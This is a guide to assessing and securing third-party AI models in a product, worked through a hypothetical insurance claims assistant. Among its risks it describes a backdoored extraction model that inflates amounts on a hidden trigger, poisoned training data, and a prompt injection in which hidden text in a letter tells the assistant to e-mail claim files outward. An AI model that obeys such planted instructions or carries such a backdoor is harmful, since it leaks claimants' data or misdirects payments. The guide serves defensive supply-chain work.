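# Assessing and securing third-party AI models in an integrated product

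## What an integrator depends on when it uses someone else's model

A system integrator is an organisation that builds a product around AI models made by other organisations, then sells or runs that product. Here, a model is a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer has set by training on data, together with the software that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Training a capable model takes data, hardware and staff that few companies have, so many companies buy or download one instead. If the product misreads or leaks a document, customers complain to the integrator, which did not train the model and often cannot look inside it.

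The product's supply chain consists of the integrator's upstream suppliers, meaning everyone whose model, data, software or service the product depends on, directly or through another supplier. Companies have checked such chains for ordinary software for years, and most of that practice also applies to products that use models. A model is harder to inspect than the other components because nobody can yet reliably work out what it will do from its billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading a software library line by line. An integrator therefore learns about a model mostly by running it, and otherwise relies on what its maker has published and on the record of where it came from (its provenance).

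### The integrator, the developer and the user

ETSI, a European standards body, divides the work by role in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator embeds, deploys or maintains one in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the result. ETSI doesn't list integrators separately, but one company can hold several roles. An integrator is a System Operator, and it also becomes a Developer when it adapts a model or builds a system around one. It then takes on a Developer's duties, such as keeping an audit trail of its design and documenting how it obtained any public training data.

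According to the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025), ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, lists "AI System Integrator" as a sub-role of AI Partner, alongside data providers, evaluators and auditors. Economists tend to use simpler terms. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes upstream developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models, from downstream deployers, which adapt them for end users. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and an integrator may be either.

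In a hypothetical example, a software company (the integrator) sells insurers a claims assistant for their claims handlers (the end-users). The assistant reads 100,000 claim forms, repair estimates, medical letters and scanned receipts a day. A hosted language model summarises claims and drafts replies. It runs on someone else's servers, so the integrator reaches it through an API (a programming interface) and never holds its files. A second model, with nine billion parameters, extracts names, dates and amounts. Its original developer published the weights, a third party trained it further on insurance paperwork, and the integrator downloaded the result. An embedding model makes old correspondence searchable by turning each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The language model can also read claim files and send e-mails through tools, which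 are pieces of ordinary software. Claimants never open the product, but they are the first people affected by a wrong figure.

### Four ways to obtain a model

The simplest arrangement is a contract with the developer for direct use of its API. The integrator can see what it sends, what the model returns and any documentation the developer publishes. It can change its prompts (the instructions and material it sends) and some settings, and it can customise the model if the developer offers that option. The developer controls everything else. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a hosting developer can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The paper treats these powers as protections against the misuse of frontier models, but they also mean that an integrator's product can change or stop working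 at a time the integrator did not choose.

A cloud company may offer the same model under its own contract. What this changes depends on who runs the servers, which is hard to tell from the product name. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude models in two forms. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the service and is the only processor of the data. AWS's certifications and audit reports apply, but new features wait until AWS has integrated them. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and new features appear the same day as on its own API, but both companies process the data and AWS's audit reports do not cover the service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* adds that data may sit outside AWS and that parts of the service may move without notice. According to Anthropic, Google runs the Claude service on Google's platform, while Anthropic runs the one on Microsoft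 Foundry.

Terms can vary from model to model, even on one reseller's platform. AWS's *Data protection* describes how Bedrock copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer doesn't see prompts or answers. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were exceptions. Under AWS's *Data retention*, they run only for customers who agree to share prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days, unless AWS has approved the account for zero retention. A customer whose settings forbid sharing gets an error. Models released before Fable 5 kept their old terms. If the claims assistant ran on Bedrock, a routine upgrade to a newer model could therefore stop it or change who holds the claimants' medical letters. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* warns that resellers that operate the service themselves also set their own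 dates for retiring models.

An integrator that downloads an open-weight model no longer depends on a host. It holds the files, can test them offline as often as it likes, and can pin the product to one exact version so that nothing changes unnoticed. But most open-weight releases include the weights without the training code or data, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, explains that an organisation can therefore keep using a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and train it further, but cannot rebuild the model with a different mix of data. It also has no guarantee that the next version will have the same licence or be released at all. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* records that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through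 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Products built on Llama kept working but could not move to Muse Spark on the same terms. Open models may also lack long-term support, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes, and nobody upstream can repair a copy on the integrator's own servers.

(An integrator can also rent an open-weight model from a host. Alibaba, for one, charges for running its own. In day-to-day use that is a hosted model, though the integrator can usually download the weights and leave.)

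The last route is a derivative, a model that a third party has altered and republished. The alteration is usually fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset to shift the weights towards a particular task. The claims assistant's extraction model is a derivative. Such models are common on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models there and found that a single IBM language model had 146 descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two alterations away from the original. Anyone who alters the model along the way can weaken or remove the original safety mechanisms without the first developer's knowledge, so the first developer's test results do not carry over to the derivative.

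Records of these lineages are poor. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work that found dependencies between models were often implicit and poorly tracked. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical description field missing or wrong. That sample presumably includes many abandoned experiments, and a single faulty field was enough for a model to be counted, so the models that companies adopt may be better documented. Integrators still cannot rely on a published lineage without checking it.

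| Route | What the integrator can see | What it can test | What it can change | Who else can change or withdraw the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own API | Inputs, outputs, published documents | Behaviour only, through paid calls | Prompts, settings, any customisation on offer | The developer |
| Same model through a cloud reseller | The same, plus the operating company's logs and audit reports | Behaviour only, on the service it buys | The same, where the reseller supports it | The reseller, the developer or both, depending on who operates it |
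| Downloaded weights | The model files, seldom the training data or code | Behaviour and the files themselves, offline | The weights, the version, the software around them | Nobody, for the copy it holds |
| Third party's derivative | The model files, plus whatever the third party recorded | The same, plus a comparison with the original if it can identify it | The same as for downloaded weights | Nobody, for the copy it holds |

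An integrator that downloads a model has to run the servers, watch for abuse and apply every fix itself. An integrator without the staff for that may well be safer with a good host, even though the table might seem to favour downloading.

### Six kinds of component

An integrator gets more than the model from outside. Guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides an AI system into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The centre published the guidance with agencies from seven other countries in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issues a nearly identical edition.

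An attacker can poison training data by planting doctored examples in it. Whoever fine-tuned the assistant's extraction model might have collected sample invoices from the web, some of them altered so that the model learns to misread one repair firm's totals. The Australian agency warns that such tampering is hard to find in large datasets, especially when the source was already compromised. An attacker can also hide code in a model file, and that code runs when someone loads the file, before the model has produced any output. Attacks through software are familiar. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by an innovation company and an Oxford research centre, describes a 2022 attack in which a package named "torchtriton" imitated a real component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and stole data from the machines of those who installed it.

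Infrastructure means the networks, servers and cloud accounts on which everything runs. New protocols for traffic between machines complicate firewall rules, and one overly broad rule could expose the assistant's store of claim files. The accelerator chips that run models need drivers and firmware, and a flaw in either could undermine the protections that run on top of them. A failure at a third-party provider also affects the services it supplies. For example, an intruder at the company that hosts the language model could read every letter the assistant sends there. The Australian agency reports several high-profile leaks through third-party services in 2025, but its guidance doesn't name them or indicate how often such leaks happen.

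Few integrators seem to know all the parts they depend on. In the survey for Plexal and GCSCC's study, 78% of respondents rated their organisation's visibility of its AI supply chain as limited or partial. That is weak evidence about companies in general, because only 18 people from 13 organisations responded, so the 78% is about 14 people, all close enough to the subject to take part in research on it. The joint guidance recommends that organisations keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of these parts.

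### Tampered files, hidden behaviour and hostile text

Hashes and digital signatures can detect tampering between supplier and integrator. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. For example, nine billion weights at two bytes each make a file of about 18 gigabytes. SHA-256, a common method, reduces that file to 64 characters, and altering a single weight gives a different result. If the hash matches the one the publisher announced, the integrator has the file the publisher intended. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the announced hash. A digital signature protects against this because the publisher computes it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid one.

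Neither technique shows that the original file was trustworthy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that such checks verify integrity against the source and do not cover changes made before publication. If the third party trained the extraction model on poisoned invoices, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid.

That leaves room for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored extraction model might read every test document correctly but report ten times the true amount whenever a certain reference code appears in the footer. Ordinary testing misses this because testers who don't know the code won't think to include it. Plexal and GCSCC describe how a backdoor can enter through the original training data, a ready-made model or fine-tuning, and they note that by the fine-tuning stage the model may already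 have passed its security checks. This last risk applies to the claims assistant, because any tests the original developer ran came before the third party's changes.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction, and it can happen even when the supplier is honest. A language model receives the integrator's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to read. A letter could include a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to e-mail the claim file to an outside address. Without tools, the model could only respond with bad text, but the integrator has given it an e-mail tool, so it can send the file.

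ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to design AI systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure of the system itself. Accidents and attacks need different evidence. Accidental problems, such as a page scanned upside down or a form in Portuguese, occur at a steady rate, so an integrator can estimate the damage from a sample. If the assistant misreads one in a thousand of the insurer's 100,000 daily documents, it makes 100 errors a day, which the insurer can plan for and check. An attacker looks for inputs that fail, sends those, and changes method when a defence appears, so a low error rate on ordinary mail gives little assurance against a hostile letter. The system can also fail because a hosted model stops responding while documents are still arriving. The integrator has to design a fallback for the product to use when this happens, whichever supplier is at fault.

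## Deciding how deeply to assess a supplier and what evidence to ask for

ETSI requires a company to carry out due diligence on every outside provider it works with and to assess the AI-specific risks of every external component, but it doesn't specify how thorough that work has to be. An integrator that treated all suppliers alike would either check too little on those that could seriously harm it or spend months on a minor search component, so it has to decide how deeply to assess each supplier before sending questionnaires.

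### Three questions that set the depth

How deeply to assess a supplier and what evidence to ask for depend on how much harm a wrong or hostile output could do before anyone notices, who can give the model text or files, and how many of the supplier's claims the integrator can test for itself.

The integrator sets the starting depth by the worst harm that a hostile output could cause or, for software and servers, the worst harm from a break-in. The assessment starts at "light" if somebody would only have to repeat a task, and at "standard" if the customer would lose time or money that they could recover. It starts at "deep" if, before anyone notices, personal data or money could leave the system or a claimant could lose a payment. The integrator then lowers the depth one step if no outsider can reach the inputs, and another if it can settle the claims that matter with its own tests, but never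 goes below light. Because these two adjustments can only lower the depth, a harmless component doesn't get a deep assessment just because it is opaque.

For the hypothetical claims assistant, the procedure gives these results:

| Component | Worst harm | Can outsiders reach it? | Can the integrator test the claims that matter? | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted language model with file and e-mail tools | Deep: it could e-mail a medical letter to a stranger | Yes, through claimants' letters | No, it cannot see what the host keeps or who reads it | Deep |
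| Extraction model, a third party's derivative | Deep: inflated figures could lead to payments | Yes, anyone can submit an invoice | No, ordinary tests miss a backdoor | Deep |
| Embedding model on the integrator's own servers | Standard: a handler misses an old letter | Yes, through the letters it indexes | Yes, with searches whose right answers it knows | Light |
| Libraries that open documents, load models and send e-mail | Deep: their code runs next to the claim files | Yes, through attachments | Mostly, by reading and scanning the source code | Standard |
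| Public repository that supplied the weights | Deep: a swapped file could run hostile code | Yes, anyone can upload | Yes, a recorded hash exposes a swap | Standard |
| Rented servers and accelerator chips | Deep: they hold every claim file | No, only the integrator's staff and programs | No | Standard |

A light assessment is enough for the embedding model only because the integrator runs it. If a host ran it, it would need a deep assessment, because every letter would pass through the host's systems and the integrator couldn't see what the host kept. Removing the language model's e-mail tool wouldn't make its assessment much lighter, because the letters would still go to an outside company.

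Assuming that a person checks every output is the easiest way to get the harm answer wrong. Spending thirty seconds on each of the assistant's 100,000 daily documents would take 833 hours a day, which would require about 104 people working eight-hour days. An insurer without those people should rate the harm as if nobody checks the outputs.

As a rough guide, a light assessment takes a few hours, in which someone reads the public documents, records the version and licence, and runs a short test. A standard one takes days and adds a questionnaire, the supplier's audit reports and a test on the integrator's own documents. A deep one can take weeks, because the integrator wants independent evidence for each important claim and a named manager has to sign the decision. These levels are coarse, and a company with staff to spare could start one level higher in every case. Any company should repeat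 the assessment when the supplier replaces the model or changes hands, or when the integrator gives the model a new tool.

### What to ask and how to read the answers

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* gives a key question to ask the supplier about each risk. Most of these questions begin with "How do you", so a sales department can answer them with general reassurances. Asking for something specific, such as a document, a date or a subcontractor's name, makes an empty answer easier to spot. The evasive answers below are invented examples.

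| Subject | What to ask for | A good answer contains | An evasive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Sources, collection dates, checks for tampering | Named sources with dates, the filters applied, and an admission where records are missing | "Carefully curated public data" |
| Access to weights | Who can read them, who can change them, and what the supplier logs | Roles and head counts, a second person's approval for changes, how long logs last | "Industry-leading security" |
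| Build and release | The steps between the last training run and the customer | A signature for each release, dated versions, tests that can stop a release, advance notice of changes | "We improve our models continuously" |
| Data retention | What the supplier stores, where, for how long, and who can read it | A period for each kind of data, including abuse logs and backups, with exceptions by model | "We never train on your data" |
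| Subcontractors | Everyone who handles the data or runs part of the service | Names, countries, tasks, and notice before a new one joins | "Trusted partners" |
| Vulnerability handling | Where to report a flaw, and what customers hear and when | A published policy, response times, a copy of a past notice | "We have had no incidents" |
| Ownership and continuity | Who controls the company, and how long each version will run | Named owners, minimum notice of retirement, what happens to data and contracts after a sale | "We are here for the long term" |

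ETSI's standard sets a usable minimum for training data records. Developers must document where public data came from, and the standard recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a site hosted poisoned pages in a given week, a developer with these records can check whether it collected anything from that site then. A supplier that won't publish its list of sources could still answer a question about one site, and an integrator should ask whether it would. For the extraction model, the integrator should ask the third party that gathered the invoices, because the original developer knows nothing about them.

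For an integrator, who can change a model's weights matters more than who can steal them. Questions about weights usually concern theft, and Plexal and GCSCC list the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA among their supply-chain incidents, but an employee who swaps in an altered version harms every customer at once. Tampering with the build process can do the same. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which Plexal and GCSCC also describe, intruders put malicious code into the company's own software update, which gave them access to thousands of networks. Checking the update's origin would not have exposed the attack, because the update did come from SolarWinds.

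A supplier that promises not to train on customers' data may still store the letters, let staff read them while investigating abuse, or pass them to a subcontractor. Data handling can also differ between two models on one platform, as Amazon Bedrock's exception for newer Claude models showed, so the integrator should ask about the exact model it plans to use. The integrator can cite ETSI's requirement that an external developer tell the company deploying its model where and how it will use, access and store end-users' data.

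A supplier that doesn't have the information requested can still give a useful answer by saying who does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a recurring study of what AI developers publish, gave companies credit for such answers. For instance, a developer that trained on rented servers and lacked the energy figures could earn the point by saying so and naming the party that had them. An integrator can then put its question to that party.

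### What suppliers disclose

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its training data, and applied them to 13 companies' flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, then settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their replies raised the average by almost ten points.

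The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic followed with 46 (one passage of the paper has 43), Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35, DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26. Midjourney and xAI shared last place with 14. The number of companies that disclosed each item is more useful to an integrator than the totals:

| Information | Companies disclosing it, of 13 |
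| --- | --- |
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Other models from which this one derives | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
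| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish information that helps them sell or protects them in court, but much less about their training data and how well their safeguards work. An integrator with one hour of a supplier's time should spend it on the bottom half of this table. It should also ask about data deletion. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not disclose in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from training data after a deletion request.

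The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak practice. The scored models are also old by now, so the scores are better evidence of a company's disclosure habits than of the documentation for its current product. Those habits can change too. The average score fell from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall must come from harder criteria, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team made several indicators stricter. But part of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. An integrator that relies on a supplier's web page should therefore save a dated copy.

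Developers that release a model's weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release their weights, averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which released the weights of the models scored, averaged about 30. Who a company sells to may matter more, since the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on the model's risks. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

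### Which evidence to trust for which claim

A supplier's own statement is the weakest evidence for claims about how a model behaves. It has some value if a contract makes it enforceable, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

The next kind of evidence is a certificate of good management, which integrators often read too much into. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks that the company assigns responsibility, assesses its AI risks and reviews its own work. SOC 2 is technically an accountant's report, and covers controls such as who can log in to which system. A Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 involves testing whether a model misreads invoices or obeys instructions hidden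 in a letter, so a supplier could hold both and still ship a backdoored model. The integrator should read the scope page first, because the report may leave out the service being bought or the subcontractor that runs it.

A system card reports a developer's tests of how a new model behaves. But the developer chose and ran those tests, and outsiders can seldom repeat them. Of the 12 companies in the Index that published capability results, only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None of the 12 disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from a model having seen the answers.

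An outside evaluation removes part of that conflict of interest. The integrator should find out who paid for it, whether the evaluator could publish freely, and which version of the model the evaluator tested, since the supplier may have changed the model afterwards. The evaluator probably didn't test repair estimates either. ETSI requires companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and recommends that independent testers with relevant skills do the security testing.

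The integrator's own test on its own documents is the best evidence of accuracy on ordinary documents, but the size of the test limits how low an error rate it can establish. Suppose the integrator labels 3,000 representative invoices by hand, runs the extraction model on them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.001. The integrator can therefore rule out error rates above one in a thousand with roughly 95% confidence. For the claims assistant, that still allows up to 100 errors a day. To lower that limit to ten, the integrator would need 30,000 labelled invoices, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The calculation also assumes that live documents resemble the test set, but an attacker will deliberately submit documents that don't.

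The order changes for claims about what happens on the supplier's own premises. Test prompts can't show whether a host deletes letters after 30 days or who can open the logs, so a Type 2 report that covers the right service is better evidence than anything the integrator can gather itself. For training data, the supplier's documentation is often the only evidence, and the integrator has to judge it by how specific it is.

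### When a supplier changes hands

NCSC New Zealand lists ownership among the things to assess, because whoever controls a supplier can influence a model's performance or bias, and that control may change. A new owner can also change prices, data terms or the country where data is stored without changing the model itself, so testing the model would not reveal these changes.

In September 2026, for example, the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the model repository Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). That promise is a supplier's statement, the weakest kind of evidence. Nvidia also develops models, so it would own the site on which rival developers publish theirs. This gives it a reason to favour its own models, but isn't evidence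 that it will. Hugging Face scored well above average for disclosure in the first Transparency Index in 2023, while Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 edition. Several other large companies also declined, so an integrator can infer little from Nvidia's refusal about what it will do with the site.

An integrator can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of the claims assistant's 18-gigabyte extraction model, along with the hash, licence text and model description as they stood on the download date. It can then keep using that version whatever the new owner decides. The copy does not secure access to future versions or to any malware scanning the site performs, so the integrator should record both as dependencies and check the terms again once the sale is complete.

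### Standards an integrator can cite

ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything that conflicts with it. The standard requires the integrator ("shall") to carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but only recommends ("should") that the integrator ensure the provider follows the standard too.

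The rule on poorly documented models is stricter. An integrator that uses one has to be able to justify the choice in writing (ETSI's example is that no other supplier existed), assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. It also has to share that document with end-users, so the insurer's claims handlers could read why their software uses a model with undocumented training data. ETSI sets no thresholds for passing, and a separate specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance.

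The American equivalents are still drafts. NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It follows the structure of the agency's Cybersecurity Framework and covers securing AI components, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions that spring. In August, the catalogue entry for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) still listed the profile as a draft, and in November the project page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave its status as reviewing comments.

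NIST's control overlays are no further along. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. In January 2026 the agency released an annotated outline for companies that use or fine-tune predictive AI (NIST, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). It is of limited use for a language model that drafts letters. The next update on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, dated 20 October 2026, is a change of name, made after an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Older documents keep their titles, so searches for either project have to cover both names.

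For now, an integrator can cite ETSI's clauses in a questionnaire and use the NIST drafts as a checklist. If a supplier claims to comply with the Cyber AI Profile, the integrator should ask which draft it means.

### When a large supplier won't answer

A ten-person integrator that spends a few thousand dollars a month has no leverage over a company the size of Google, which may well answer a questionnaire like the one above with a link to a help page. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) supports this objection. Wan and colleagues, who came from several leading universities and could offer publicity, asked 23 developers for a report. Seven (30%) agreed to provide one, down from 74% the year before. Of those that declined, one company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said such transparency was unsuitable for companies serving businesses, and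 a third said its team was too busy.

The integrator can instead fill in the questionnaire itself. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports on all 13 models. The models are out of date, but the reports still show where each company keeps its information. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched websites, code repositories, model documentation and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent over the same kinds of source. On average, for each company, the agent found material that the manual search had missed on 13 indicators, and missed material that the manual search had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. The manual search took the team weeks, but an integrator with seven subjects and one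 supplier has far less to cover.

Suppliers may disclose more when customers ask together than when each asks alone. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies had published something, and the team attributes some of the new disclosures to its own questions. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the effect of asking. A trade association could send one questionnaire on behalf of 50 small integrators. The insurer that buys the claims assistant could ask too, and may already be a large customer of the same cloud company.

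In Plexal and GCSCC's small survey, 28% of respondents (about five people) said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. An integrator that stays with a supplier without getting an answer should assume the unfavourable one. For example, if the host won't disclose how long it keeps letters, the integrator can plan as though the host keeps them forever, and remove names and medical details before sending anything.

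Small suppliers may not answer questions either. Suppose the third party behind the extraction model is one person who no longer answers e-mail, and nobody can find out which invoices were used to train it. The integrator could write the justification that ETSI requires and add controls around the model. Or it could fine-tune the original developer's weights on invoices it has collected and checked itself. This costs more at the start, but the integrator would know which invoices were used.

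## Contract terms and legal duties

A supplier can ignore a questionnaire but is bound by a signed contract. EU law also requires some suppliers to give integrators documents, however small the integrator is. The supplier's contract limits what an integrator can promise its own customers. If the contract gives the claims assistant's model host three days to report a break-in, the integrator can't promise to notify the insurer within one day.

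### Six contract terms

The table lists the terms that matter most for the hypothetical claims assistant. The periods are examples, and a large host may refuse some of them.

| Term | Failure it prevents | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notice | The host finds an intruder on Monday and the integrator reads about it in the press on Friday | A number of hours, a defined trigger, a named contact |
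| Version changes and retirement | A new version starts reading dates differently overnight, or the old one disappears before the integrator has tested its successor | 30 days' notice of a change, six months' notice of a retirement |
| Use of customer data | Claimants' letters end up in a training set | A list of permitted uses that excludes all others, a retention period for each kind of data, the same limits for subcontractors |
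| Audit | The host stops following its own deletion policy and no outsider finds out | A yearly Type 2 report on the service being bought, and answers to written questions after an incident |
| Continuity | The supplier closes, changes hands or suspends the account | Notice before suspension, a transition period, return of data, a contract that binds any buyer |
| Split of security duties | Each side assumes that the other is watching for stolen passwords | A list of tasks with one owner for each |

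A contract clause that bans unannounced changes should still let the host make urgent fixes, such as security patches, at once and report them the same day. It should also define "version", because a host can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by altering the filters or hidden instructions around it.

A ten-person integrator will rarely use a contractual right to inspect the host's data centre, and a host with thousands of customers is unlikely to grant one. But the insurer may insist on more than a yearly report. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers' contracts with technology suppliers to contain certain terms, including audit and exit rights when the service supports a critical or important function. The integrator could therefore owe the insurer access that the host never agreed to give, so it should find out what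 the insurer needs before signing with the host.

Companies tend to overlook security duties that involve both of them. The host patches its servers, and the integrator guards its API keys (the passwords with which its software calls the model). But if someone uses a stolen key to send ten times the usual traffic, the host sees the traffic first, while the integrator knows what is usual. Unless the contract makes one of them responsible for detecting such misuse, each can reasonably leave it to the other.

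### Rewriting an incident clause

Suppose the host's standard terms contain this sentence:

> The supplier will promptly notify the customer of any material security incident.

The host decides what "promptly" and "material" mean. It could wait until the end of a six-week investigation, write to the integrator's billing address and still argue that it had complied. Changing "promptly" to "within 24 hours of confirming an incident" helps little, because the host also decides when it has confirmed one.

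Manufacturers face the same problem under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets reporting deadlines that run from the moment a company becomes aware of a problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to define what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment. A better clause for the claims assistant does both:

> The supplier will phone and email the contact in Schedule 2 within 24 hours after any of its staff or subcontractors has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has read, changed or removed the customer's data without permission, or has tampered with a model version the customer uses. The first notice will give the facts known so far, the data and versions concerned, and any steps the customer should take. The supplier will send daily updates until it confirms or rules out the suspicion, then provide a dated record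 of what it knew and when. If it misses a deadline, the customer may end the contract without charge and recover its reasonable costs of investigating and notifying others, up to the limit in clause 12.

This clause is an illustration that a lawyer would adapt to the governing law. Without the dated record, the integrator would struggle to prove that the host was late. The clause will also produce false alarms, which someone at the integrator has to answer, including at weekends. But it lets the integrator promise to notify the insurer within 24 hours of hearing from the host, so the insurer should hear at most 48 hours after the host first had grounds for suspicion.

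### When an integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act applies to integrators outside the EU if people in the EU use their product's output. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The integrator is therefore the provider of the claims assistant, even though it trained none of the models, and the insurer is the deployer.

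Most of a provider's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by their purpose. The entry closest to the claims assistant in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave out motor and home insurance. The Irish law firm William Fry, in its commentary *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, interprets the draft as also leaving out systems used solely for claims management. On that reading, the claims assistant isn't high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, so the integrator should look for a final text before relying on this.

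The word "solely" matters because, as William Fry notes, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. Under the Act, a system's instructions, technical documentation and sales material determine its purpose. One line in a brochure saying that the assistant helps set health insurance premiums could therefore bring it within the rules.

Selling the assistant to a public health authority would bring it under a different entry, on access to public benefits. The European Commission says this entry covers a tool that summarises medical reports for benefits decisions, but exempts the tool because its task is narrow and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. An integrator could hardly rely on that exemption if the authority's case handlers had no time for this review.

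A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer adapted the claims assistant to price health policies, the insurer would become the provider. The integrator would then have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

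A provider owes none of that help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that doesn't want the work should include this restriction in its own terms. It should also check for the same restriction in the terms of any ready-made AI system it plans to build on, because the supplier would then not have to help it.

A host's new model version could count as a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An integrator with a high-risk product would benefit from describing expected upgrades, and the tests each must pass, in its first assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, the Commission's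 AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The provider must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. The security measures must, where appropriate, address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model and attacks on confidentiality. The mention of pre-trained components matters most to an integrator because it makes the provider responsible for tampering that happened before the provider received the model.

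### What suppliers owe the integrator

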